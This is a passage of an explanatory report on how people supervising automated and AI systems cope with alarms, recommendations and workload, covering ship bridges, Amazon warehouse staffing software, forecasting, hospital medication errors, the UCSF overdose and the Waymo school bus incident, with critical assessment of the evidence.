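The captain of another very large cruise ship wrote to the researchers that alarms interfere with the work. During arrivals, an alarm for leaving the planned route corridor sounded every 10 or 15 seconds, because the corridor has to be narrow near a pier. It sounded on 12 displays, slightly out of step, at more than 85 decibels on a bridge that is otherwise as quiet as an office. The person steering could not always hear the officers' orders. The captain had already turned down every setting that seemed safe to change and thought the team was now more likely to miss an important alarm.

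### How crews cope

Only about 29 per cent of the ten most typical alarms that watchkeepers encountered required them to act. A survey of British control rooms in the 1990s found 26 per cent. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that crews in the later study considered fewer than 10 per cent of alarms worth acting on. Both shipping figures could be right, because the first is for kinds of alarm and the second is probably for every alarm that sounded, most of which came from a few useless kinds.

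In a major fault or a demanding operation, 38 per cent of engine-room officers said they always had to accept alarms without time to read them, compared with 19 per cent on the bridge. About 15 per cent of all watchkeepers said this never happened.

Engineers often silence an alarm instead of acknowledging it. An acknowledged alarm can sound again if the reading returns to normal and then crosses the limit, but a silenced alarm stays blocked. An engineer who silences a faulty fuel tank level alarm to stop the noise will also get no warning if the tank later overfills. During one cruise ship's departure, observers noted 42 alarms, of which the watchkeeper silenced 34 as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in the same period. The observers missed the others because several sounded at once or because the watchkeeper had already silenced them.

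It is sensible to silence an alarm that is almost always wrong, but the ship's designers still count that alarm as a safeguard. Lloyd's Register considers alarm fatigue a direct contributor to three accidents, including the *Viking Sky* blackout. It has not compared accident rates on ships with many alarms and ships with few, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

A few faults produce a large share of the alarms. On the 11 ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up 39 per cent of the total on average, ranging from 12 to 90 per cent. On one ship, two valves fitted the wrong way round in the steam plant kept triggering temperature alarms. A researcher spent seven days on board and worked with the crew to deal with six of that ship's ten most frequent alarms, and the owner later dealt with the other four.

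Lloyd's Register said in a press release, published by Professional Mariner, that this cut the ship's alarms by almost 50 per cent over six months. According to the conference paper, the ten alarms had sounded 223,621 times in the preceding six months, almost half the total, and the two reported reductions add up to 223,525. The saving therefore seems to be the number of alarms the crew would have avoided if the repairs had been in place from the start, rather than a comparison of counts before and after. Since the top ten had changed from the year before, new faults may have replaced some of the old ones. The repairs were still worth making, and they needed no new technology.

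### AI on the bridge

Some companies now sell camera systems that use machine learning to spot other vessels and warn the officer. The alarms that researchers could identify in the Mediterranean recordings came from older systems, so the recordings can't be used to estimate how many alarms these new tools add or remove. A tool that only adds warnings will make a crowded bridge noisier. Combining radar, chart and camera information in one tool could help, but officers would still have to check it.

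*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studied software that proposes a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. A ship's officer either approves the manoeuvre or takes control. The planner, a conventional optimiser with no machine learning, considers many combinations of speed and course. It gives each one penalties on seven criteria, such as collision risk, breaches of the international collision rules and departure from the planned course, and proposes the one with the lowest total.

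The researchers wanted officers to understand why. Their software compares the proposal, τ*, with an alternative, τ′, such as staying on course or turning the other way, and finds the cost on which the proposal has the biggest advantage:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_f \left[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\right]$$

Suppose that staying on course has a penalty of 60 for collision risk and 0 for changing course, while turning right has penalties of 10 and 20. Turning has the lower total, 30 against 60, because it saves 50 points on collision risk. The display shows the officer that turning keeps the ship farther from the other vessel but omits the 20-point penalty for changing course.

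Showing one reason keeps the screen uncluttered, but that reason always favours the software's proposal. An officer trying to decide whether the software is wrong would learn more from the best argument against the proposal. Seeing only supporting reasons may lead people to check less, which would increase the risk of automation bias.

Four experienced officers tried the system in four simulated encounters. They found that the explanations helped them understand the software's aims, especially with several vessels around, but could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing the explanations only on request or in complicated situations, though a study of four people is too small to settle whether that would be better. The software also received perfect data on the other vessels' positions, so the officers never had to deal with a faulty sensor.

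A larger group was cautious about following such advice. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, pictures of two collision scenarios. Participants first judged each situation themselves, then saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation. On average they were neutral about trusting the assistant, and they mostly said it had not changed what they intended to do. Their trust was about the same in a simple encounter and in dense traffic.

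The assistant was always right, and the participants' own answers were mostly right too, so they had little reason to change their minds. The study cannot show whether officers would follow a wrong recommendation. In their comments, participants expected the assistant to save time and give young officers confidence. They worried that it would fail if its sensors failed or someone jammed the satellite signal, and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves.

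### What a warehouse manager watches

Emergencies are less obvious in a large warehouse than on a ship, but there are more things to watch. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek described Evan Shobe, the general manager of an Amazon warehouse near Seattle, at a desk with nine screens. Blue dots showed thousands of robots carrying shelves, yellow figures showed the people who loaded and unloaded them, and green lines showed the conveyors that took orders to the trucks. The site could process more than a million items a day and had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers.

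A warehouse manager watches for places where work is about to pile up. If a conveyor jams, orders build up behind it while packers farther along run out of work. The manager then has to decide whether to wait for the repair, send people elsewhere or slow the supply of goods. The decision also depends on the forecast of the day's orders, because moving ten people to packing helps only if the orders arrive.

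Amazon says its operations managers constantly monitor dozens of dashboards while they deal with breakdowns and move people and equipment around. It gave this as the reason for Project Eluna, an AI agent it announced in 2025. Eluna combines past and live data from across a building, tries to predict bottlenecks and recommends actions. A manager can ask it where to move people. Amazon planned to try it on sorting at a warehouse in Tennessee during that year's holiday season.

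Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, and there seems to be no independent evaluation. Amazon has since added a note to its announcement that it no longer uses Blue Jay, the robotic system it introduced at the same time, but the note does not mention Eluna.

As with AI drafts in hospitals, any time saved depends on how much the manager still has to check. If Eluna recommends moving 15 people from receiving to sorting, the manager can accept the advice in seconds or go back to the dashboards to check the volumes in both areas. A manager who stops watching the dashboards may also lose the awareness needed to step in when the agent fails. To judge the pilot, one would want to know how long managers spent on their screens with and without Eluna, how often they rejected its advice, and how many bottlenecks went unnoticed.

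### Software that moves the staff

Managers have disagreed with algorithms most openly over staffing. In 2019 Amazon told the managers of Shobe's warehouse to follow AutoFlow, a program that recommended how many people each station needed, with updates every 15 minutes. Managers could override it when something went wrong, but Amazon mostly told them not to. Shobe thought his own team did better at first. The program overreacted to small changes in demand, moving workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. It improved with time, and Amazon moved much of the troubleshooting to an office in Arizona, where employees could monitor a handful of warehouses at once.

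A newer system, Full Facility Load Balancing, recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Over a ten-hour shift, it makes about 200 calculations, compared with AutoFlow's 40. If one in ten led to a recommendation, a manager would have 20 to consider each shift.

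Some managers resisted the system. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account of the same reporting from July 2026, describes one who asked engineers to switch it off before hearing why. Managers said it moved workers away after a brief dip in packages, even though the work might return minutes later. It also left some workers idle while different programs caught up with one another. One manager complained that it could not tell a tall, strong worker from a small woman of 67 when it chose who should chase packages.

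BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also reports that managers found loopholes to add staff hours and worried that their own areas had too few people. A manager who is judged on one department has a reason to keep staff there even when another department needs them more. Some overrides may therefore have improved a manager's figures while making the warehouse as a whole run worse.

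Amazon argues in internal documents that nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy unless the algorithm is in control. That is partly right, because when a manager rejects a move the algorithm recommends, nobody learns what would have happened. But Amazon could find out without taking the decision away from managers everywhere. It could follow the algorithm on some randomly chosen shifts and the managers on the others, then compare late packages, idle time and injuries.

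Amazon told Business Insider that the documents described early tests at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final decisions. The documents set out plans for stricter enforcement in 2026. They also estimate that the system could save nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year, but this is not evidence that it works. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

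Nobody measured the managers' workload, so these accounts do not show that they were overloaded. But having to follow a system's advice and answer for the result is probably stressful in itself. A shift supervisor in Oregon told Bloomberg Businessweek that breaks were never possible and he sometimes napped in his car after 12-hour shifts before driving home. Hundreds of people reported to him, so the software was only part of his workload.

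### Workers whom systems direct

Most people in an automated warehouse take direction from the software rather than supervise it. A screen or phone app gives each worker the next task, records how long it took and flags those who fall behind. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research into how Amazon warehouse workers experience this. These workers struggle mainly with pace, monotony and lack of control, and less with dividing attention among systems.

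The physical effects of automation are mixed as well. Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* cites a 2025 study of Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019, which found that sites with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than other sites but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The researchers suggested a faster pace might explain the increase. This is one of the few outcome studies in warehouse automation, but it does not cover supervisors' errors.

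The division between managers and workers may become less clear. Amazon plans to bring a new version of its Proteus robot to Europe in the first half of 2027. Workers will be able to give it tasks in plain language, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. A worker who sends three robots to fetch containers has to remember what each is doing and notice if one goes to the wrong place. This is supervisory control even if the worker isn't called a supervisor, and the worker may also have to meet a rate for handling packages.

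### Trucks, cranes, trains and aircraft

The remote assistant for a driverless truck does much the same job as one for a self-driving taxi, but the truck's weight and speed change the risks. For example, a truck might stop before roadworks because the cones do not match its map. The assistant checks the camera images, works out which lane is open and confirms a path, and the truck then drives itself. A loaded truck stopped beside a fast road is a hazard to other traffic, so the assistant has reason to hurry. Assistants may also have to arrange a tow, speak to the police or tell a customer about a delay, which can occupy them long after the truck stops needing guidance.

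Companies publish almost nothing about this workload. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, was among those that refused to give figures to Senator Markey.

At automated container ports, cranes stack containers in the yard, and a remote operator handles the awkward parts, such as lowering a container onto a waiting truck. From a control room, the operator takes over one crane by camera, finishes the move and goes to the next waiting crane. A traditional crane driver sits above the load, feels the crane move and works with one machine all day. The remote operator gets a new scene every minute or two and has to judge distances from a screen. The control room is safer and more comfortable, but the operator switches between tasks more often. Terminals usually track container moves per hour, which would help identify a slow operator but not one who is close to a mistake.

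The evidence is better for railways. Balfe and colleagues used a simulator to test expert railway signallers, who set the routes that trains follow. At the lowest level of automation, the signallers set every route. At the middle level, trains followed predefined paths, and at the highest, software chose the routes from the timetable. The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, both when trains ran normally and when the researchers disrupted the service. Performance also varied least between signallers at the highest level.

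This is encouraging because automation might be expected to add work during disruption. But the software kept running in the disrupted phase, so that phase tested difficult traffic rather than software failure. The software was also conventional and followed a timetable. It might be less helpful to a freight dispatcher on a long single-track line where trains do not keep to a timetable.

Air cargo dispatchers plan routes and fuel, then follow several flights at once, watching for weather or technical problems that call for a change. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, studied pilots and dispatchers who used a computer to plan new routes around bad weather. An early recommendation from the software influenced how people understood the situation as well as which route they chose. It also made them more likely to accept a poor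 plan that the software had produced because it lacked relevant information. Having an expert make the final decision therefore gave less protection than it seemed to. The experiment is nearly 30 years old, but an AI-generated plan can influence a dispatcher in the same way today.

### Overriding a forecast

Demand planners decide how much of each product a company should make or stock. Software forecasts demand from past sales, and the planner may change the forecast, for example to account for a coming promotion that isn't in its data. Researchers can study these overrides unusually well because sales figures a few weeks later show whether the planner or the software was closer.

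For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it, and increases were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this to optimism.

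A planner probably makes a large change for a definite reason, such as a lost customer, and a small one because the number looks slightly off. Even a change in the right direction can do harm if it goes too far. If the software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 104, raising the forecast to 106 halves the error, but raising it to 110 increases the error from four units to six. A change helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the software's error, so there is little room for improvement when the software is nearly right.

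Small overrides also take time. A planner who makes 300 small changes to forecasts a month, at two minutes each, spends ten hours on them. Ignoring small discrepancies would save that time and may make the forecasts more accurate.

The software in the 2009 study used conventional statistics. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting*, examined how planners at a large retailer changed forecasts from a machine-learning system. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large reductions were rarer and usually more accurate. On average, the changes did not significantly improve the forecasts. Planners may have less to add when the software already accounts for prices and promotions.

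Amazon's managers, who looked for ways to add staff, were also pushing the software's numbers upwards. Planners and managers may both fear shortages more than surpluses, because it is easier to blame someone for an empty shelf or a late package than for extra stock or an idle worker. If so, some of the apparent optimism is self-protection, and better forecasts alone would not remove it.

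## Do overloaded supervisors make more errors?

The claim that supervising many AI systems leads to accidents combines three claims: more systems increase a supervisor's workload, a higher workload leads to more errors, and those errors hurt someone. Each can be false while the others are true. An additional system may reduce a nurse's workload, a heavily loaded nurse may make no errors, and most errors on a ward harm nobody.

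The claims also rest on different kinds of evidence, so each needs its own grade. A reasonable standard is to call evidence strong if researchers varied the workload themselves and measured the result in real work, moderate if they did only one of these, and weak if they relied on self-reports or single accidents.

### Does each extra system add load?

Some systems add to workload and others reduce it. In the pooled experiments behind the lumberjack effect, people mostly reported less workload as the automation did more. Railway signallers also reported less workload when software set the routes, and doctors felt less strain with an AI scribe. But radiologists reading prostate scans took longer with AI, which gave them more to inspect without taking over any of their work.

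Much less is known about what happens as one person supervises more systems. The best-known figures come from the survey behind the phrase "AI brain fry". Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside, questioned 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* that March.

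People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort and 19 per cent more information overload (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*). Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* reports that perceived productivity rose from one AI tool to two, rose less from two to three, and then dipped. Rogelberg writes that it "plummeted" from the fourth tool on, so the size of the fall is unclear.

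The survey's three-tool figure does not establish a limit on how many AI systems a person can supervise. Workers rated their own productivity, and a "tool" could be anything from a chatbot that drafts emails to a program that handles whole tasks. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* quotes the researchers describing the limit as three AI agents at the same time, which is different from three tools in a working week. The survey also compares different people, so those who use five tools may have had more scattered jobs to begin with than those who use two.

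Studies of software and technology workers have found similar effects. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI tools increased employees' workload and burnout. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) cites a study in which software engineers had to keep re-prompting an AI tool until its answer was good enough to use, and each round added switching and fatigue.

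In the BCG survey, workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had burnout scores 15 per cent lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. This helps to explain why some people find AI a relief and others find it exhausting. Handing over dull work seems to improve how people feel about the job without restoring the attention that checking takes.

The evidence that extra demands raise load is moderate because it includes controlled experiments and workplace reports, but there is only weak evidence that load rises with the number of systems, whatever those systems do.

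### What the survey adds about mistakes

In the BCG study, 14 per cent of people who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). When the researchers asked about errors, this group scored 11 per cent higher on minor errors and 39 per cent higher on major ones than those who had not experienced such fatigue. Minor errors were easy to correct, while major ones had consequences for safety, outcomes or significant decisions, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*.

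A score that is 39 per cent higher does not mean 39 per cent more mistakes. Suppose people rated how often they made major errors from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and those without brain fry averaged 1.5. A score 39 per cent higher would be about 2.1. The average would move from between "never" and "rarely" to roughly "rarely", which can't be converted into a number of mistakes per week. The group that reported brain fry was also small, with only about 208 people even if everyone in the survey used AI.

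Heavy users may also do more work. Julie Bedard, one of the survey's authors, told Axios that she and her colleagues had seen the problem in people known as high performers. If such a person finishes twice as many tasks as a colleague and makes 1.4 times as many mistakes, their error rate per task is 30 per cent lower.

The researchers surveyed each person only once, so cause and effect could run either way. A worker who has let a serious AI mistake through may start to check everything, which would increase both oversight and fatigue. The question also named AI as the cause of the fatigue, so people who were tired for several reasons had to judge how much of it was due to AI.

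People's general attitude to their employer could also affect all their answers. Those who thought their organisation valued work-life balance had mental fatigue scores 28 per cent lower, a bigger difference than the 12 per cent associated with heavy oversight. Gabriella Kellerman, a co-author, gave some evidence against this explanation in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*. She said that the people with brain fry did not have burnout, although one would expect burnout if they were simply unhappy at work. But more of them intended to quit (34 per cent, against 25 per cent of the others).

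The survey also has limited relevance to hospitals and freight. Marketing staff reported the most brain fry, at 25.9 per cent, and legal staff the least, at 5.6 per cent. HCAMag's list of job types has no clinical category, and its closest match for warehouse managers is "operations", at 17.9 per cent. Unlike a marketing manager who is tired of checking drafts, a nurse at 4 a.m. can't stop and come back the next day.

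BCG also advises companies on how to adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the message that AI is valuable but needs careful management. That does not make the figures wrong, but BCG's summaries differ in how firmly they state the cause. One version of *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* says that brain fry can increase employee errors, while the fuller summary says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. A single survey can support only the cautious wording, and it is weak evidence that load causes errors.

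### Errors that observers counted

Researchers who watch people at work and count mistakes avoid most of these problems. They have usually studied interruptions, which are easier to observe than load. Interruptions are not the same as overload, but people who supervise several systems face more of them because more alerts break into their other tasks.

*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known of these studies. Observers shadowed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine to 720 patients. The researchers compared these observations with the patients' charts. They counted procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity properly, and clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

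Each interruption to nurses giving medication was associated with 12.1 per cent more procedural failures and 12.7 per cent more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3 per cent per dose with no interruptions to 4.7 per cent with four. More experienced nurses made no fewer clinical errors and had more procedural failures.

The raw figures are less clear-cut. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3 per cent of uninterrupted doses and 38.9 per cent of doses with three interruptions, but only 175 doses had exactly three. Across all 2,266 interrupted doses, the share was 24.7 per cent, slightly lower than for uninterrupted doses. The 12.7 per cent comes from a statistical model and need not match these shares, but it seems that one interruption made little difference and that errors became more common only with several. Procedural failures were more common with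 interruptions, as one would expect, occurring in 69.6 per cent of uninterrupted doses and 78.6 per cent of interrupted ones.

The type of medicine could also explain part of the rise. A drug that takes ten minutes to mix gives colleagues more time to interrupt and the nurse more steps to get wrong. A quarter of the doses given without interruption still had a clinical error. The research team's own summary in the Safety and Health Informatics in Practice Series (2011) describes interruptions as only one contributor to errors.

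Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*, applied a similar method to doctors. Two observers followed 36 emergency doctors at another Sydney hospital for 120 hours and saw 28 of them write 239 medication orders on paper charts. A pharmacist who did not know what the observers had recorded then checked the orders and found 208 errors. Most were procedural, such as a missing maximum dose. The 27 clinical errors included an order for 50 milligrams of a thyroid drug instead of 50 micrograms, a thousand times the intended dose.

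Doctors made clinical errors at 2.8 times the usual rate when they were interrupted while prescribing, but interruptions had no detectable effect on procedural errors. Multitasking showed the opposite pattern, with 1.9 times as many procedural errors. Westbrook and her co-workers suggest that choosing the right drug is the hardest part of prescribing, so it suffers most when something else takes the doctor's attention.

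The doctors also took a working memory test, in which people judge sums while remembering letters. Doctors made 19 per cent fewer errors for every ten extra points they scored on the 75-point scale. This is some of the better evidence that overload causes errors. If errors happen when a task demands more mental capacity than a person has, people with more capacity should make fewer of them under the same conditions.

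Sleep had the largest effect. Doctors who said they had slept less than usual made clinical errors at about 16 times the rate of those who had slept normally, although they had slept only about an hour less on average. This estimate rests on 27 errors and 11 observation sessions with poorly rested doctors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from five to 56 times. The result suggests that mental fatigue increases errors, but it does not reliably show by how much.

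The researchers also reported that the department's workload (patients per doctor, weighted by urgency) had no effect on errors. But they kept a factor in their calculations only if it changed the estimates for interruptions or multitasking by more than 10 per cent. Their result is therefore good evidence that busy periods do not explain the effect of interruptions, but much weaker evidence about whether busy periods themselves cause errors.

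In *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured both load and errors in the same nurses. An observer watched them keep records during 145 shifts at a Chinese hospital. Record-keeping took an average of 85 minutes per shift and was interrupted about 20 times, or once every four minutes. The observer noted 158 errors or near errors, and the nurses corrected 68 per cent of the errors themselves. At the end, the nurses filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

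Shan and colleagues found that nurses with higher workload scores performed worse, but also that performing worse made nurses feel more negative and then rate their workload higher. Nurses filled in the questionnaire after the work, so one who had just typed a diagnosis into the wrong patient's record may have remembered the whole task as harder. The study also defined error broadly enough to include a slow log-in.

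A French randomised trial could not test whether fewer interruptions lead to fewer medication errors, because its intervention did not significantly reduce interruptions. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, assigned 29 hospital units either to have nurses wear a vest asking people not to interrupt them or to carry on as usual. Errors occurred in 7.1 per cent of doses with the vest and 6.2 per cent without, a difference that was not significant.

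The trial's data allow a comparison like the Sydney one. Nurses made errors in 6.9 per cent of interrupted doses and 6.5 per cent of uninterrupted doses. The number of patients each nurse was looking after made no significant difference either. Of the 29 nurses who answered a survey afterwards, 93 per cent still believed that interruptions led to medication errors.

### When interruptions do damage

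Experiments can show whether interruptions cause errors, because the researcher decides who gets interrupted. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* describes a simulated chemotherapy clinic in which significantly more nurses made medication errors when interrupted. Of 18 nurses, 16 made an error checking the volume in a syringe during an interruption, and 17 made one programming a pump. Westbrook and her colleagues cite another simulation in which every anaesthetist who responded immediately to an interruption failed to check a blood product before giving it to the patient.

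Diagnosis seems to be more robust to interruptions. In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which a total of 150 trainee doctors diagnosed written cases with or without interruptions. In one experiment, the interruptions were word puzzles. In another, they were realistic requests, such as an intern asking for advice about a different patient, and came in the middle of a case that the doctors could not reread. In the last, the doctors also worked under time pressure.

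| Study | Task | Measure | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook, Woods and colleagues | Giving medicines | Doses with a clinical error | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Berdot and colleagues | Giving medicines | Doses with an error | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Alajaji and colleagues | Diagnosis, interrupted by puzzles | Accuracy score (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| | Diagnosis, interrupted by medical requests | Accuracy score | 0.94 | 0.95 |
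| | Diagnosis under time pressure | Accuracy score | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Interruptions did not significantly change doctors' accuracy in any of the experiments. Interrupted doctors took longer in every experiment, but the difference was significant only with the medical requests. They may have protected their accuracy by spending more time, which a supervisor with a queue of alerts cannot always do. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* also found no loss of accuracy when emergency doctors stopped listening to a medical student to check a heart trace for signs of a heart attack. However, that experiment scored only how accurately they read the heart trace, not how the interruption affected the care of the student's patient.

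One explanation for the mixed results is that interruptions do the most harm when people have to remember where they were in a task. A nurse programming a pump has to remember a number and a place in a sequence, while a doctor reading a case still has most of the facts on the page. If so, a supervisor interrupted while comparing an AI summary with a chart would be more likely to make an error than one interrupted while looking at a single image. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI output.

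A review by Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, found 19 studies of distraction in emergency departments, only one of which had directly examined task errors. Another review, *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians*, reports an inconsistent link between multitasking and errors. Overall, the evidence that load causes errors is moderate for tasks with several steps to remember and weak for other tasks. Its main gap is that the interruptions came from people, phones and ordinary equipment, and none of these studies counted the errors of someone supervising several AI systems.

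### From errors to harm

Most of the errors observers counted were minor. In the emergency department, 94 per cent were of insignificant or minor severity and the rest were moderate. In the French trial, about three-quarters of the errors after the vests were introduced had no clinical impact, and none could have threatened a life. The researchers rated the harm an error could have done, but did not follow patients to see whether it did any. Klanjšek and colleagues concluded that existing studies of emergency departments do not establish that distraction harms patients.

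Harm is difficult to study because it is rare. If one dose in 1,000 harmed a patient and overload raised this to 1.5 in 1,000, researchers would need to watch about 78,000 doses given by overloaded nurses and another 78,000 given by nurses with a normal load to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Observers in the Sydney medicines study saw about 8.5 doses an hour over 505 hours. At that rate, each group would take more than 9,000 hours to observe.

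The lack of data linking these errors to harm is therefore no reason to think they are harmless. In that example, a hospital that gives a million doses a year would have 500 extra patients harmed, and a study of the usual size would not detect the increase. But anyone who claims to know how many people AI overload has injured is guessing, because the evidence that these errors injure people is weak and consists mainly of individual accidents.

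### A massive overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013 a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, then the head of hospital medicine there, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor* and wrote about it in a series of articles, *The Overdose* (2015). In an interview with UCSF (2015) he stressed that the error happened in a completely wired hospital.

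The error began with a wrong entry in one field of an electronic order. The record system repeatedly flagged the dose as excessive, and each time a person decided to keep it, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The order then went to a pharmacy robot, which picked and packed the pills. A pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something odd about packing 38½ pills as one dose, according to the technology blog Rough Type.

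The nurse was the last check before the boy took the pills, which he survived. In GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter recalls asking her what she had been thinking. She said she had thought he was a good kid for taking all those pills, and then she started to cry.

Several checks protect a patient better than one only if each person looks afresh. If three people each miss one error in ten and check independently, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the second and third don't check because they assume the first already has, one in ten gets through. At UCSF, each person had reason to think that somebody, or the computer, had already approved the dose.

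The hospital's own analysis found numerous faults in its systems, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). The most common explanations for the overdose are the number of alerts and the staff's trust in the record system. Nobody measured the workload at each step. The case is therefore good evidence of alert fatigue and automation bias, which can affect even people with plenty of time, but only indirect evidence of overload. All the systems involved were conventional.

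### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is now investigating the remote assistant's mistake that Senator Markey's report mentioned. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

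A self-driving car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus while the car waited. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. By then six vehicles had passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, but there was no crash.

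In this case the software was right to stop, and the person there to catch its mistakes made the error. But Waymo's software also had trouble with school buses. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the company said in December that a software fault had contributed to cars stopping for a bus and then driving on. It recalled 3,067 vehicles to update them.

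The NTSB has established the error but not its cause, and its preliminary report does not cover the assistant's workload. The assistant might have answered too quickly because several requests were waiting, because they were bored, because they had a poor view of the stop arms, or because they saw other cars driving past and concluded that the signals were off. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know how many requests the assistant had handled in the previous hour, how long this answer took and what was on the screen. They would also need to know how often assistants get such questions right, because one wrong answer in 100,000 and one in 50 call for very different responses. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB has added an incident from 25 March to the same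 inquiry.

### Alarms on the *Viking Sky*

The 2019 *Viking Sky* blackout is a clear case of overload. Official investigators noted about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds. An engineer who needs two seconds to read an alarm could have read only five of them in that time.

The alarms came after the ship had lost power, so they cannot have caused the blackout. At most they delayed the recovery, though any delay was dangerous because the ship was drifting towards a rocky coast in a storm. Lloyd's Register counts alarm fatigue as a direct contributor to the accident, but the timing of those 1,000 alarms does not support so broad a claim. The alarms were conventional, like those at UCSF. The system in Austin did use machine learning, but nobody has yet established that the person was overloaded.

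### Would people do better without the systems?

Even so, a tired supervisor with good software often makes fewer errors than a rested person without it. Berdot and colleagues cite a US study in which medication errors fell by 45 per cent after a hospital introduced bar-code checks, which stop a nurse who has the wrong drug or patient. Breast screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it and needed far fewer readings.

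Interruptions from the new system would have to be very frequent to cancel a gain of that size. Suppose bar codes cut the share of doses with an error from 7.5 to 4.1 per cent, and the scanner adds one interruption to every dose. If each interruption really raises errors by 12.7 per cent, as the Sydney figures suggest, the rate would rise to 4.6 per cent. It would take about five extra interruptions per dose to cancel the benefit.

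*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October study in which researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to judge whether an AI's answers were sound, some alone and some with an AI assistant. People were right 62.5 per cent of the time alone, and 61.7 or 64.5 per cent of the time with help, depending on the assistant. But when the AI was wrong, those working alone caught 36.7 per cent of the mistakes and those with help only 20.6 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed with help, but more of the errors came in the cases where a human check was most needed. Like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions, these participants showed automation bias.

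A fair comparison also has to hold staffing constant, because employers rarely add a system without changing anything else. A hospital that replaces several bedside sitters with one person watching video in five facilities has changed both the technology and the number of patients per observer. The software could reduce errors while the staffing cut increases them, and a study that compared only "before" and "after" would measure only their combined effect. Even if errors fall overall, staffing may still be inadequate. If unaided staff make 100 errors a month, well-supported staff with automation make 40 and overloaded staff with the same automation make 60, the automation has reduced errors but the overload still adds 20 a month.

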